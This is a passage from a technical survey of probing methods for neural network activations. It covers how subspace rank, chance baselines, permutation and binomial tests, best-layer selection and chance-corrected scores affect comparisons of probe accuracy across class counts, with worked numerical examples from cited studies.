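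The ten pairs of class names that were furthest apart on the first component each combined two different categories, such as a cat and a building. These pairs lost 76% of their separation on components two to five. Pairs from the same category that were far apart on the second component kept only 22% of that separation on the first. A one-dimensional subspace made from the first component should therefore suit a probe that distinguishes cats from buildings much better than one that distinguishes cat breeds. Agarwal and colleagues measured distances between class names but did not train probes on this data, so the loss in accuracy can't be calculated from these percentages alone.

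Metz, Hill and O'Toole (2025), in *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space*, fine-tuned the image model EVA-02 on four kinds of image, namely objects, whole people, high-quality faces and low-quality faces. A linear classifier identified the kind of image from its representation with 99.9% accuracy in the full space, and it was still highly accurate with only the first three principal components. It was much less accurate with later groups of three. Recognising individual people and objects needed about 100 components to come within 0.02 of the area under the ROC curve achieved in the full space.

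The first three components were enough for the four-way task, which is striking because four classes can use at most three directions. But we cannot tell from this result how much of the contrast comes from class count, because the four-way task is also much coarser than recognising a face, and performance on the two tasks is measured differently.

A low-dimensional subspace can also work well for some classes and fail on others. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) projected the activations of ResNet-18 onto the leading directions, chosen for their effect on the network's output, and let the rest of the network classify images of domestic cats. With directions from an earlier version of the method, accuracy was reasonable for two of the cat classes and close to zero for the others. The leading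 directions favoured the classes that the network already separated by a wide margin.

Chormai and colleagues changed the selection method to account more for variation in the activations and in the network's sensitivity to them. About 100 dimensions were then enough to recover the network's original accuracy on the task. They measured the network's own answers and did not train a probe on each subspace. A trained probe might have recovered some of the failing classes. Still, the result is a reason to look at accuracy class by class. In an eleven-class task, a probe that scores 90% on two equally common classes and zero on the other nine averages 16%, which a reader could mistake for weak performance on all eleven.

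Using labels to choose the directions usually helps. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions in which the class means are far apart relative to the spread within classes, and it yields at most $K-1$ directions for $K$ classes. *Supervised Dimensionality Reduction Revisited* (Kumar, Karhana and colleagues, 2026) compared LDA with principal components on six frozen image networks. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, probes on 99 LDA directions scored 1.8 to 3.9 percentage points higher than probes on 99 principal components.

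Projecting onto $K-1$ directions can still lower accuracy, even when the directions are chosen with labels. On CUB-200, a collection of 200 bird species, probes on 199 LDA directions scored 2.1 to 7.1 points lower than probes on all features. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to subtle cues, such as beak shape, that the projection discards. The LDA directions must have been worse than those used by the probe on all features, because that probe is also linear and so uses at most 199 directions.

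The loss on birds may come partly from a lack of training data, and not only from the similarity of the species. CUB-200 has only about 30 training images per species, which may be too few to estimate the LDA directions well. On CIFAR-100, LDA beat the full features on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the usual 500 training images per class. When Kumar and colleagues cut this to about 50, LDA fell behind by 3.0 points on ResNet-18 and 3.9 on ResNet-50.

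### What a random projection does to class means

Randomly chosen directions favour neither coarse nor fine distinctions, but they bring all the classes closer together. Let $\delta$ be the difference between two class means in a $d$-dimensional space, and let $V$ hold $r$ random perpendicular directions of unit length. On average, each of the $d$ dimensions carries an equal share of the squared length of $\delta$, so

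$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V^\top \delta \rVert^2 = \frac{r}{d}\,\lVert \delta \rVert^2.$$

A typical distance between class means therefore shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{r/d}$. If the noise has the same standard deviation in every direction, its standard deviation along each remaining direction is unchanged, so the separation relative to the noise shrinks by the same factor.

For example, projecting 1,024 dimensions onto 256 random ones halves the distances. With classes that start 2 apart and noise of 0.5, the effect depends strongly on the number of classes:

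| Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Chance-corrected before | Chance-corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 84% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 86.7% | 46% | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Eleven classes can span at most ten dimensions, far fewer than the 256 available, so a shortage of dimensions cannot explain the result. The classes keep almost exactly the same arrangement and only move closer together. Even so, the eleven-class probe loses about half its chance-corrected accuracy, while the two-class probe loses less than a third.

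A very small random subspace shrinks the distances between some classes much more than others. With a single random direction in a wide layer, about 38% of class pairs end up with less than half the typical projected distance, compared with about 1% with ten random directions. Eleven classes form 55 pairs, so if all of them start equally far apart, one random direction leaves about 21 pairs this close. A two-class property has only one pair, so its accuracy can differ a lot between random draws, depending on whether that pair ends up close.

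Noise in real activations is rarely equal in all directions. A random direction picks up roughly the average noise variance of the whole space, so random projection harms a property stored in unusually low-noise directions more than the factor $\sqrt{r/d}$ suggests. This matters when a researcher uses random subspaces of the same rank as a control, because the control itself penalises properties with many classes.

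### Experiments that vary the rank

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, tested how small a subspace could be before a probe lost much accuracy. They used the older language models ELMo and BERT. Their tasks included choosing among 45 part-of-speech tags for a word and among 45 grammatical relations between two words. For each rank, they trained a projection of that rank together with a small nonlinear classifier that read its output, so the labels determined which directions the projection kept. They then recorded the lowest rank at which accuracy came within five percentage points of the best.

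| Task | Labels | Rank needed for real labels | Rank needed for arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 45 | 4 to 10 | 26 to 256 |
| Grammatical relation | 45 | 3 to 6 | 24 to 512 |

The ranges cover three layers of ELMo and five of BERT. A probe for 45 classes could use 44 dimensions, but ten or fewer were enough for the real labels. The same number of arbitrary labels needed many more dimensions. Another task with arbitrary labels had only three classes and still needed 7 to 23 dimensions. The number of dimensions a probe needs therefore depends on how the labels relate to the structure of the activations, as well as on the number of classes.

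A nonlinear classifier can draw curved boundaries within a small subspace, which could make low ranks look better than they would with a linear probe. Hernandez and Andreas checked for this by training linear probes at the same ranks. In the first layer above ELMo's word embeddings, the linear probe for grammatical relations scored 96% with all dimensions and 91% with three. In BERT's last layer, the part-of-speech probe scored 88% with all dimensions and 85% with ten. Across both real tasks and all eight layers, linear probes lost at most five points.

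Some labels are much more common than others in ordinary text, so a probe can misclassify many rare ones and stay within five points of the best accuracy. These small losses therefore do not mean that three dimensions hold 45 relations equally well, since the probe may be separating only a handful of common classes. A test with 45 equally common labels would penalise a three-dimensional subspace more.

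Kumar and colleagues ran a more recent test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are equally frequent, so a few common classes could not dominate the average accuracy. On two of their networks, they compared probes using 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 99 directions, chosen by either LDA or principal components. For both methods, accuracy rose at every step up to the $K-1$ limit of 99, and LDA was more accurate at every rank. Using more than 99 dimensions did not always help. On ResNet-18, the probe with all 512 features scored 62.9%, compared with 67.0% for 99 LDA directions and 65.1% for 99 principal components.

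Neither the 45-label tasks nor the CIFAR-100 sweep isolates the extra penalty for having many classes. Both vary the rank but keep the number of classes fixed, so they show how much a many-class probe loses in a small subspace but not how much a two-class probe would lose on the same activations. Comparing the two sets of results would not isolate the penalty either, because they differ in networks, data, label frequencies and how the directions were chosen.

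In another experiment, Hernandez and Andreas changed both the number of labels and the rank. For example, they kept only the verb tags and labelled every other word "N/A", which left seven classes. Keeping only the present-tense verb tags left four. They looked for a small subspace that distinguished verbs inside the one for all parts of speech, then a smaller one for present-tense verbs inside the verb subspace. They did the same for nouns and proper nouns. They found such nested subspaces in many layers, though not all, and those for nouns or verbs had roughly half the rank of the one for all 45 tags.

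This agrees with the idea that fewer classes need fewer dimensions, but the relation is loose. In BERT's last layer, the seven-class verb task needed three dimensions and the five-class noun task needed four. Merging the other tags into "N/A" also changes the label frequencies. Most words are not present-tense verbs, so always answering "N/A" already gives high accuracy, which makes the 95% target that Hernandez and Andreas set for these tasks easier to reach at low rank.

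A cleaner experiment would draw sets of two, five and eleven equally common classes from one label set and probe the same activations at several ranks, averaging over many draws. If the researcher chose the directions separately for each set, using the weights of a probe trained on all dimensions, the two-class probe would reach its full accuracy at rank 1. The eleven-class probe might need a rank of up to 10. How much accuracy it would lose at lower ranks depends on how the network arranges the classes, so it can't be calculated from the number of classes alone.

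## Choosing the chance level and testing against it

With $K$ equally common classes, chance accuracy is $1/K$, but in most label sets some classes are more common than others. A guesser that uses label frequencies or a word's position in the sentence can beat $1/K$ without using any activations. Test sets are also finite, so a probe that has learned nothing will sometimes beat chance by luck. To compare probes with different class counts, a researcher needs a suitable guesser for each property and a margin by which the probe must beat that guesser's score.

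### Guessers that know only the label frequencies

Suppose a share $p_k$ of the examples has label $k$, and a guesser answers $k$ with probability $q_k$ whatever the input. The guesser is right when its answer happens to match the label, so its expected accuracy is

$$c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k q_k.$$

Three choices of $q_k$ are common. The last column gives their accuracy when 90% of the examples have one label and 10% have the other.

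| Guesser | Rule | Expected accuracy | 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | every label equally often | $1/K$ | 0.50 |
| Proportional | each label as often as it occurs | $\sum_k p_k^2$ | 0.82 |
| Majority | always the most frequent label | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.90 |

A probe that scores 88% on this task is 38 points above the uniform guesser, 6 points above the proportional one and 2 points below the majority one. No guesser that ignores the input can be more accurate than the majority rule, because $c$ is a weighted average of the label frequencies and so cannot exceed the largest of them.

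Uniform guessing doesn't use the label frequencies and scores $1/K$ even when they are uneven. It is a fair reference for a balanced test set, where all three rules agree. Proportional guessing gives each label with the right frequency but ignores the examples. A trained probe can easily do better, even if the activations contain nothing useful. A softmax probe can still learn the label frequencies through its constants $b_k$, and because it answers with the highest-scoring class, it will then give the majority label every time. The majority baseline is therefore the minimum for a trained probe's accuracy.

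Label frequencies can account for much of the variation between published accuracies. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, combined 20 studies that classified satellite and aerial data. The share of the most common class explained 61% of the variation in accuracy between studies. None of the other 13 features they examined, including the number of classes, improved the model. The sample is small and probing tasks may differ, but ranking these studies by raw accuracy would partly have ranked them by how uneven their labels were.

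The best guesser also depends on the score. *MoVa* (2025), a study of classifying moral values in text, calculates chance for F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of positive cases found). If a share $r$ of $N$ examples is positive and the guesser answers "positive" at the same rate, it finds $r^2N$ true positives on average. Precision, recall and F1 then all equal $r$, which was 0.19 in that dataset. The same guesser's accuracy would be 0.69.

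Always answering "positive" would raise F1 to $2r/(1+r)$, or 0.32, but lower accuracy to 0.19. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, give a general solution for two classes, the Dutch Draw. It labels randomly chosen examples positive, in whatever proportion maximises the score in use. They prove that no guesser that ignores the input can do better, provided that the examples are in random order and the score does not depend on that order. For balanced accuracy, every guesser that ignores the input scores $1/K$, so the choice of guesser makes no difference.

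### Guessers that know something about the input

A probe can beat the majority baseline by reading something that merely goes along with the property. Suppose a probe labels nouns as subjects or objects, and the two are equally common. If 80% of the nouns in the first half of a sentence are subjects and 80% of those in the second half are objects, a guesser that knows only the position is right 80% of the time. In general, the best guess from a nuisance variable $Z$ has accuracy

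$$c_Z = \sum_z P(z)\,\max_k P(k \mid z).$$

This is the majority baseline calculated separately for each value of $Z$ and then averaged. It is never lower than the overall majority baseline. The researcher should find the most common label for each value on the training data and score those guesses on the test data. If $Z$ is very detailed, such as the exact sentence, each value may occur only once, and the guesses would look perfect if scored on the training data.

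This baseline matters when comparing properties because a nuisance variable rarely predicts both equally well. Position in a sentence may predict grammatical role well but topic barely at all, so subtracting $1/K$ from both accuracies would make the grammatical probe look better than it is.

A researcher can also balance the data so that the nuisance variable no longer predicts the label. Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues (2016) did this in *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* with brain scans of 77 autistic and 77 typically developing people. They chose groups with similar average IQ, age and head movement, because a classifier could otherwise have separated the groups by IQ. Balancing controls only for the variables the researcher thought of, and it throws data away.

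For text, a stricter baseline is a classifier trained on surface features, such as length, punctuation and short character sequences. *Excess Separability* uses one when testing whether probes can detect benchmark items that a language model saw during training. In WikiMIA, a dataset that contrasts Wikipedia texts from before and after a training cutoff, the two groups differ in topic and vocabulary, and a surface classifier with no access to the model under study had a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. A probe that scored 0.80 there would be well above 0.50 but below the surface classifier. On training and validation text from the Pile, a large text collection, the same kind of classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.52, so 0.50 was a reasonable chance level.

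Unlike a formula, a surface classifier has to learn from data, and it can learn badly. In simulations for *Excess Separability*, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570 as the number of surface features grew from 96 to 1,200. The larger set was no less informative in principle, but the classifier had to estimate more weights from the same examples. When *Excess Separability* tested the probe's largest lead over this baseline across layers, the false detection rate rose from 3% to 99%. A probe restricted to ten dimensions could gain a similar unfair advantage over a baseline with thousands of features. Tuning the surface classifier's penalty on large weights and trying smaller feature sets makes the comparison fairer.

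A good rule is to set the chance level with the strongest baseline that lacks the information at issue. If the claim is that a layer contains some information about tense, the baseline should use the label frequencies but not the words. If the claim is that the network infers tense from context, the baseline should also use the word itself, because an ending such as "-ed" often reveals the tense.

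A baseline can also be too strong for the claim. A classifier that reads the whole text can predict topic from the vocabulary, and a topic probe may never beat it. That result would count against a claim that the network adds topic information beyond the vocabulary, but topic could still be readable from the layer. When comparing two properties, the researcher should make the same kind of claim about both and give both baselines the same kind of information.

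### How far above chance a score must be

A guesser with an expected accuracy of 50% will rarely score exactly 50%. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, a warning to neuroscientists who classify brain signals, generated sets of pure noise and divided each one arbitrarily into classes. With few examples, standard classifiers reached accuracies of 70% or more on two classes, although there was nothing to learn. (Small samples can also produce scores below chance, as Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) discuss in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*.)

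If the test items are independent and the guesser is right on each with probability $c$, the number of right answers $X$ out of $n$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(X \ge z) = \sum_{i=z}^{n} \binom{n}{i} c^i (1-c)^{n-i}.$$

Each term is the probability of exactly $i$ right answers. There are $\binom{n}{i}$ ways to choose which items are right, and each way has probability $c^i(1-c)^{n-i}$. For a test at the 5% level, we find the smallest count that the guesser exceeds no more than 5% of the time. With two equally common classes and 200 items, that count is 112, or 56%. The probe therefore needs at least 113 right answers, because a guesser gets 112 or more right slightly more than 5% of the time and 113 or more slightly less than 4% of the time.

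Combrisson and Jerbi give these thresholds for the 5% level:

| Test items | 2 classes | 4 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 58.0% | 32.0% | 18.0% |
| 200 | 56.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |

In *From pronounced to imagined*, Alonso-Vázquez, Mendoza-Montoya and colleagues (2025) calculated a threshold of 24.5% for a study of imagined speech with five classes and 200 items. When $n$ is large, the threshold is roughly $c + 1.645\sqrt{c(1-c)/n}$, so halving the margin above chance takes four times as many test items.

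With uneven labels, $c$ should be the stronger baseline, not $1/K$. For the 90/10 split and 200 items, setting $c = 0.90$ gives a threshold of 93.5%. A probe with 92% accuracy would fall below this threshold, even though it would easily pass a test against uniform guessing.

A guesser that uses position or surface features gives its own answer for each item, which allows a sharper test. We count only the items that either the probe or the guesser, but not both, gets right. Suppose the probe alone is right on 30 items and the guesser alone on 14. If they were equally accurate, each of these 44 items would be equally likely to favour either one, and 30 or more would favour the probe about 1% of the time. This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which applies because both classifiers are tested on the same items and labels.

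The accuracy a probe needs to reach significance depends on the number of classes, and a significance test does not measure how clearly a layer represents a property. Suppose two probes each have a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.08 on 200 items. With two classes, the raw accuracy is 54%, which is not significant at the 5% level. With eight classes, it is 19.5%, which is above the 18% needed for significance at the 1% level. So if a topic probe reaches significance and a tense probe does not, this is not evidence that topic is easier to read.

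The binomial formula also assumes that test items are independent. Words in the same sentence share context and often share labels, so two hundred words from twenty sentences may provide much less independent evidence than two hundred words from separate sentences. The thresholds in the table would then be too low.

### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates the chance distribution from the data themselves. The researcher breaks the link between activations and labels by shuffling the labels, then runs the experiment again to see what score it produces. The steps are:

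1. Run the whole procedure with the true labels and record the score.
2. Shuffle the labels among examples that are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would make no difference if the activations held no relevant information.
3. Rerun every step that uses the labels, including the choice of subspace, the tuning and the training of the probe, and record the new score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $N$ shuffled scores, and count the number $b$ that are at least as high as the real one.
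5. Calculate $p = (b+1)/(N+1)$.

If 12 of 999 shuffled scores are at least as high as the real score, then $p = 13/1000 = 0.013$. Adding one to both numbers counts the true labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can never be zero. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

The groups chosen in step 2 determine which guesser the probe has to beat. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset keeps their overall frequencies, so a probe trained on shuffled 90/10 labels will tend to score close to 90%. Shuffling only among words at the same position also keeps the link between label and position. If the probe can read position from the activations, the shuffled scores will centre near the position baseline $c_Z$. If every word in a document has the same topic label, the researcher should shuffle labels between whole documents, since shuffling individual words would create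 label patterns that cannot occur in the real data.

Step 3 is incomplete if the researcher uses the true labels to choose ten directions and then shuffles labels only for the final probe. This favors the real score because the directions were chosen to suit the true labels, not the shuffled ones. Linear discriminant analysis therefore needs a new set of directions for each shuffle. Principal components can stay the same because they don't depend on labels, but if the researcher chose their number by comparing accuracies, that choice needs to be repeated for each shuffle.

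Refitting the probe matters even without a search for directions. *Excess Separability* compared a permutation test with a bootstrap that resamples the test items but keeps the trained probe fixed, and so leaves out the variation that comes from training. In simulations with no real effect and a nominal error rate of 5%, the permutation test gave false detections 2.0% to 2.5% of the time, and the bootstrap did so 3.0% to 8.7% of the time.

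Thousands of refits can be quick with ridge regression, the linear method the paper uses. Its predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the activations, so the researcher can calculate them once and reuse them for every shuffle. This shortcut does not work for a softmax probe. With 1,000 items in each of two classes, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds after a 6.5-second setup, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting from scratch.

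The binomial test is better when the researcher has fixed one probe in advance, the test items are independent and the guesser's accuracy is known. It is then exact and takes no computing. The permutation test is better with cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each part after training on the others. The training sets overlap, so the errors are not independent. NIMH's *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides on classifying brain scans, recommends the binomial test without cross-validation and the permutation test with it.

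The two methods can give noticeably different thresholds. Alonso-Vázquez and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while 24 people imagined saying five Spanish words. They tested a small neural network on the recordings with five-fold cross-validation, and also retrained it 500 times on shuffled training labels.

| Task | Trials | Binomial threshold | Permutation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
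| Two words | 80 | 58.75% | 64.10% |
| Five words | 200 | 24.50% | 26.05% |

When trained only on imagined speech, the network distinguished "no" from "agua" ("water") with an average accuracy of 62.5%, which is between the two thresholds. Alonso-Vázquez and colleagues used the stricter thresholds throughout.

Shuffling also works for scores whose chance level has no simple formula. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) measures how well each class forms a connected region in a network's activations. With random labels, the same analysis gave average scores of about 25% for 4 classes, 13% for 8 and 5% for 20, all close to $1/K$ because the classes had similar sizes.

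A permutation test does not automatically account for uncertainty in a baseline that the researcher estimates separately. *Excess Separability* corrects its probe scores with a baseline from a random split of the reference items. For a model deliberately trained on test questions, one result had $p = 0.0075$ with the baseline held fixed. Including the baseline's variation between splits raised $p$ to 0.0745.

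Failing either test is weak evidence that the activations are uninformative. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021), in *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, found that accuracy can have less power to detect a difference between two populations than a test designed for that purpose. Accuracy discards information because it counts a barely correct prediction the same as a clearly correct one. If the only question is whether two classes differ at all, a direct test may detect the difference with fewer examples.

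### The best of many layers

Researchers often probe every layer and report the best one. Even if no layer contains the property, the highest of many scores will usually be above chance. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) calculates how far above chance it will be on average. The paper is about choosing prompts for language models, but the same mathematics applies to layers.

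Let $t$ independent guessers answer $n$ items, and let $F(k)$ be the probability that one of them gets at most $k$ right. The best guesser gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$. The probability that the best score is exactly $k$ is the difference between two such terms, so the expected best accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t\right].$$

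The next table applies this to 32 layers and 200 test items with equally common classes. Its last column gives the 5% threshold for the best layer, the smallest score for which $F(k)^{32}$ is at least 0.95.

| Classes | Chance | Threshold for one layer | Average best of 32 | Threshold for best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 13.5% | 14.6% | 16.5% |

For both class counts, the average best score is above the single-layer threshold. With two classes, at least one of the 32 uninformative layers would pass the single-layer test about 70% of the time. Searching over ranks or token positions as well makes the problem worse, since 32 layers at five ranks each give 160 chances to pass by luck.

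Using more test items greatly lowers the accuracy expected from the best of several random guessers. Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of ten guessers on a two-class task averages 57.5% on 100 items, while on 1,000 items it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that figure. They also chose the best of up to 200 prompts for each of six language models on 16 tasks. Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 did not beat the expected best of as many random guessers as there were prompts.

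Scores from real layers are not independent, because neighbouring layers of a residual stream share most of their content and all the probes are tested on the same labels. A lucky score at one layer often comes with lucky scores nearby. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the best score would still average 50%. The figures in the table are therefore upper estimates for 32 uninformative layers, and a threshold based on them may miss a real but modest effect.

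A permutation test can account for the correlation between layers. For each shuffle, the researcher gives all layers the same shuffled labels, retrains a probe at every layer and keeps only the highest score. The researcher then compares the best score from the real labels with these maxima. Because the activations don't change, the shuffled scores keep this correlation, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate the number of independent layers.

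Alternatively, the researcher can choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its accuracy on another. The ordinary chance level then applies to the second score, because a layer that scored well by luck on the first set has no advantage on the second. When data are scarce, Kassraian-Fard and colleagues recommend nested cross-validation for choosing features and tuning a classifier, and the same method works for choosing layers. An outer loop holds back one part of the data at a time for testing, and an inner loop divides the rest again to choose the layer. Different outer rounds may pick different layers, so the resulting accuracy describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than any one layer.

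Skipping the correction also distorts comparisons between class counts. In the table, choosing the best of 32 uninformative layers adds 7.3 points with two classes and 4.6 with ten. On the chance-corrected scale, these gains are 0.15 and 0.05.

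## Putting scores with different class counts on one scale

A significance test can show that a probe beats guessing, but not whether it predicts its property better than another probe predicts a different one. To make that comparison, researchers rescale the scores. The usual scales all fix the value for guessing, and some also fix the value for perfect accuracy. Scores in between differ from scale to scale, so the choice of scale can determine which property appears better encoded.

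### Difference, ratio and chance-corrected accuracy

As before, $a$ is a probe's accuracy and $c$ is the chance level for its task.

| Score | Formula | At chance | With every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from chance | $a - c$ | 0 | $1 - c$ |
| Ratio to chance | $a/c$ | 1 | $1/c$ |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | $(a-c)/(1-c)$ | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy minus chance and accuracy divided by chance both have maximums that depend on the number of classes. If classes are equally common, chance is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. A perfect two-class probe is then 50 points above chance, and a ten-class probe exceeds that margin with an accuracy of 61%. The ratio favours many classes even more, since a perfect two-class probe scores 2 and a ten-class probe scores 2.1 with an accuracy of 21%.

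Chance-corrected accuracy has the same floor and ceiling for every task. Rewriting it as

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

makes clear that it is the share of the guesser's errors that the probe removes. It also has a second reading. Suppose a probe knows the answer for a share $q$ of the examples and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy is $q + (1-q)/K$, and solving for $q$ gives the chance-corrected accuracy with $c = 1/K$. The correction therefore works perfectly if adding classes leaves $q$ unchanged. A probe with $q = 0.8$ would score 90% with two classes and 82% with ten. Real probes also have examples they half know, on which extra competitors do more damage, and in the earlier example with accuracy $9/(k+8)$ the same activations gave 90% and 50%.

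The same formula appears in work without probes. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) trains small transformers on tasks such as finding the majority bit in a string. It counts a task as solved at a given input size when chance-corrected accuracy reaches 90%. With balanced labels, that requires 95% raw accuracy for two classes but 91% for ten.

The formula also works for regression, where there are no classes. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities from language-model representations of their names. It divided each probe's error by the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets and subtracted the result from 1. For BERT, a small nonlinear probe scored 0.479 on coordinates and 0.694 on population. These scores are not directly comparable,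 because the coordinate score uses distance in kilometres and the population score uses squared error, which exaggerates improvements. Taking the square root of the population error ratio lowers the population score to 0.45, slightly below the coordinate score.

When averaging over tasks, one can correct for chance by question format or question by question. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a test of language models' self-knowledge, corrects the accuracy for each question format before averaging, with chance at 1/2 for one format and 1/3 for the other two. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, corrects every question separately because the number of options varies. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer to a question with $K$ options scores $-1/(K-1)$, which is −1 with two options and −0.25 with five.

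Correcting scores for chance before averaging them can give a different result from correcting the average. Suppose a test has 100 two-option and 100 five-option questions. One model gets 80 of the two-option questions and 60 of the five-option questions right, and another gets 60 and 80 right. Both have 70% accuracy against an average chance level of 35%, so correcting the average gives both 0.54. Correcting each question's score before averaging gives the first model 0.55 and the second 0.475.

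Some published accuracies need conversion before any of this. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats each possible mark as a class and gives 10% as chance for ten classes. But its accuracy formula averages the accuracies of $K$ one-against-the-rest decisions. Each wrong answer makes two of those decisions wrong, so the average is

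$$1 - \frac{2(1-a)}{K}.$$

With ten classes, uniform guessing scores 82% on this scale. Inserting $c = 0.10$ into the correction would make a useless classifier look good.

### Uneven labels: one probe, several corrected scores

With uneven labels, even two-class probes are hard to put on one scale. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 402 of them wrongly and refused to answer 147. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations, because the model gives them fluently and confidently. A linear probe then had to predict from the activations at the end of the question, before the first word of the answer, which of the two would follow. At the last layer it produced these results:

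| | Probe predicts a wrong answer | Probe predicts a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (402) | 369 | 33 |
| Refusals (147) | 25 | 122 |

The probe is right on 491 of 549 questions, or 89.4%. Always predicting a wrong answer is right on 402, or 73.2%. The majority baseline makes 147 errors and the probe makes 58, so correcting for the majority gives

$$\frac{491-402}{549-402} = \frac{89}{147} = 0.605.$$

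Cohen's kappa uses the same formula with a different guesser. This guesser ignores the input but gives each answer as often as the probe does. The probe predicts a wrong answer 394 times and a refusal 155 times, so the guesser's expected accuracy is

$$c = \frac{402}{549}\cdot\frac{394}{549} + \frac{147}{549}\cdot\frac{155}{549} = 0.601,$$

and kappa is $(0.894 - 0.601)/(1 - 0.601)$, or about 0.74.

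Adjusted balanced accuracy starts from the share of each class that the probe gets right. Here that is 369/402, or 0.918, for wrong answers and 122/147, or 0.830, for refusals. Their mean, the balanced accuracy, is 0.874. Chance on this measure is $1/K$, so the adjusted score is

$$\frac{0.874 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.75.$$

The three results differ because the labels are uneven. When all classes are equally common, the chance level in kappa is $1/K$ regardless of how often the probe predicts each class, and balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. Kappa, adjusted balanced accuracy and chance-corrected accuracy then equal one another for any number of classes, so switching between them cannot remove a class-count effect from balanced data.

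On uneven data, kappa and adjusted balanced accuracy also depend on which errors the probe makes. Suppose Kazei's probe still made 58 errors, but all of them were missed refusals. Kappa would be 0.69 and adjusted balanced accuracy 0.61. If all 58 were false alarms, meaning wrong answers classified as refusals, kappa would be 0.76 and adjusted balanced accuracy 0.86. The majority-corrected score would be 0.605 in both cases. Balanced accuracy is much higher with false alarms because 58 errors are 14% of the 402 wrong answers but 39% of the 147 refusals.

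Adjusted balanced accuracy would stay at 0.75 if refusals were more or less common, provided the probe recognised the same share of each class. This helps when comparing properties with different label frequencies, but it also means that a class with five test examples counts as much as one with five thousand. *Refit the Probe* includes a probe that reads bracket counts in Python code, for which overall and balanced accuracy differed by up to 0.55. Only 7 of the 16 possible labels occurred in 2,000 chunks, and most of those 7 labels were rare. When classes are missing from the test set, $K$ in the correction should be the number of classes that do occur, since the others have no examples to average over.

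Kappa's guesser depends on the probe's predictions, which can hide or reveal a bias. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures how often a language model's answers agree with its own later judgements of them, and instead sets chance from the test format, at 1/2 for a yes-or-no judgement. If two judges each independently say "yes" 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items. Correcting for chance at 1/2 gives a score of 0.64, while kappa is zero because their shared preference for "yes" explains all the agreement. With either guesser, a negative score means less agreement than chance.

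*NeuroAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of models that read electrical brain activity, rescales balanced accuracy so that chance is 50% and perfect classification is 100% for every class count. It converts the binomial significance threshold in the same way, so each dataset keeps its own threshold on the common scale. Rescaled scores have the same chance level and maximum as two-class accuracy, but they do not predict the accuracy that two classes would give. In the $9/(k+8)$ example, the ten-class score of 50% becomes 72%, while the two-class accuracy was 90%.

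A stronger guesser changes the result more than the choice among these formulas. Kazei also trained classifiers that never see the activations, and the best of them, using only the words of the question, predicted refusals with 82.0% accuracy. Against that baseline, the probe's corrected score is $(89.4-82.0)/(100-82.0)$, or 0.41. The same comparison for three models, each at its best layer, reverses the order of the raw accuracies:

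| Model | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Corrected for majority | Question-text baseline | Corrected for question text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.8% | 91.9% | 0.48 | 93.6% | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.4% | 73.2% | 0.61 | 82.0% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.9% | 53.6% | 0.65 | 67.6% | 0.50 |

All three probes have two classes, so class count doesn't explain the reversal. Llama refuses so often that a probe that always predicted refusal would nearly always be right. Llama's corrected scores are also the least certain, because a few more or fewer errors change them a lot. Kazei notes that Llama's 2.2-point lead over the text baseline is within the variation between test folds.

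### AUROC and its multiclass averages

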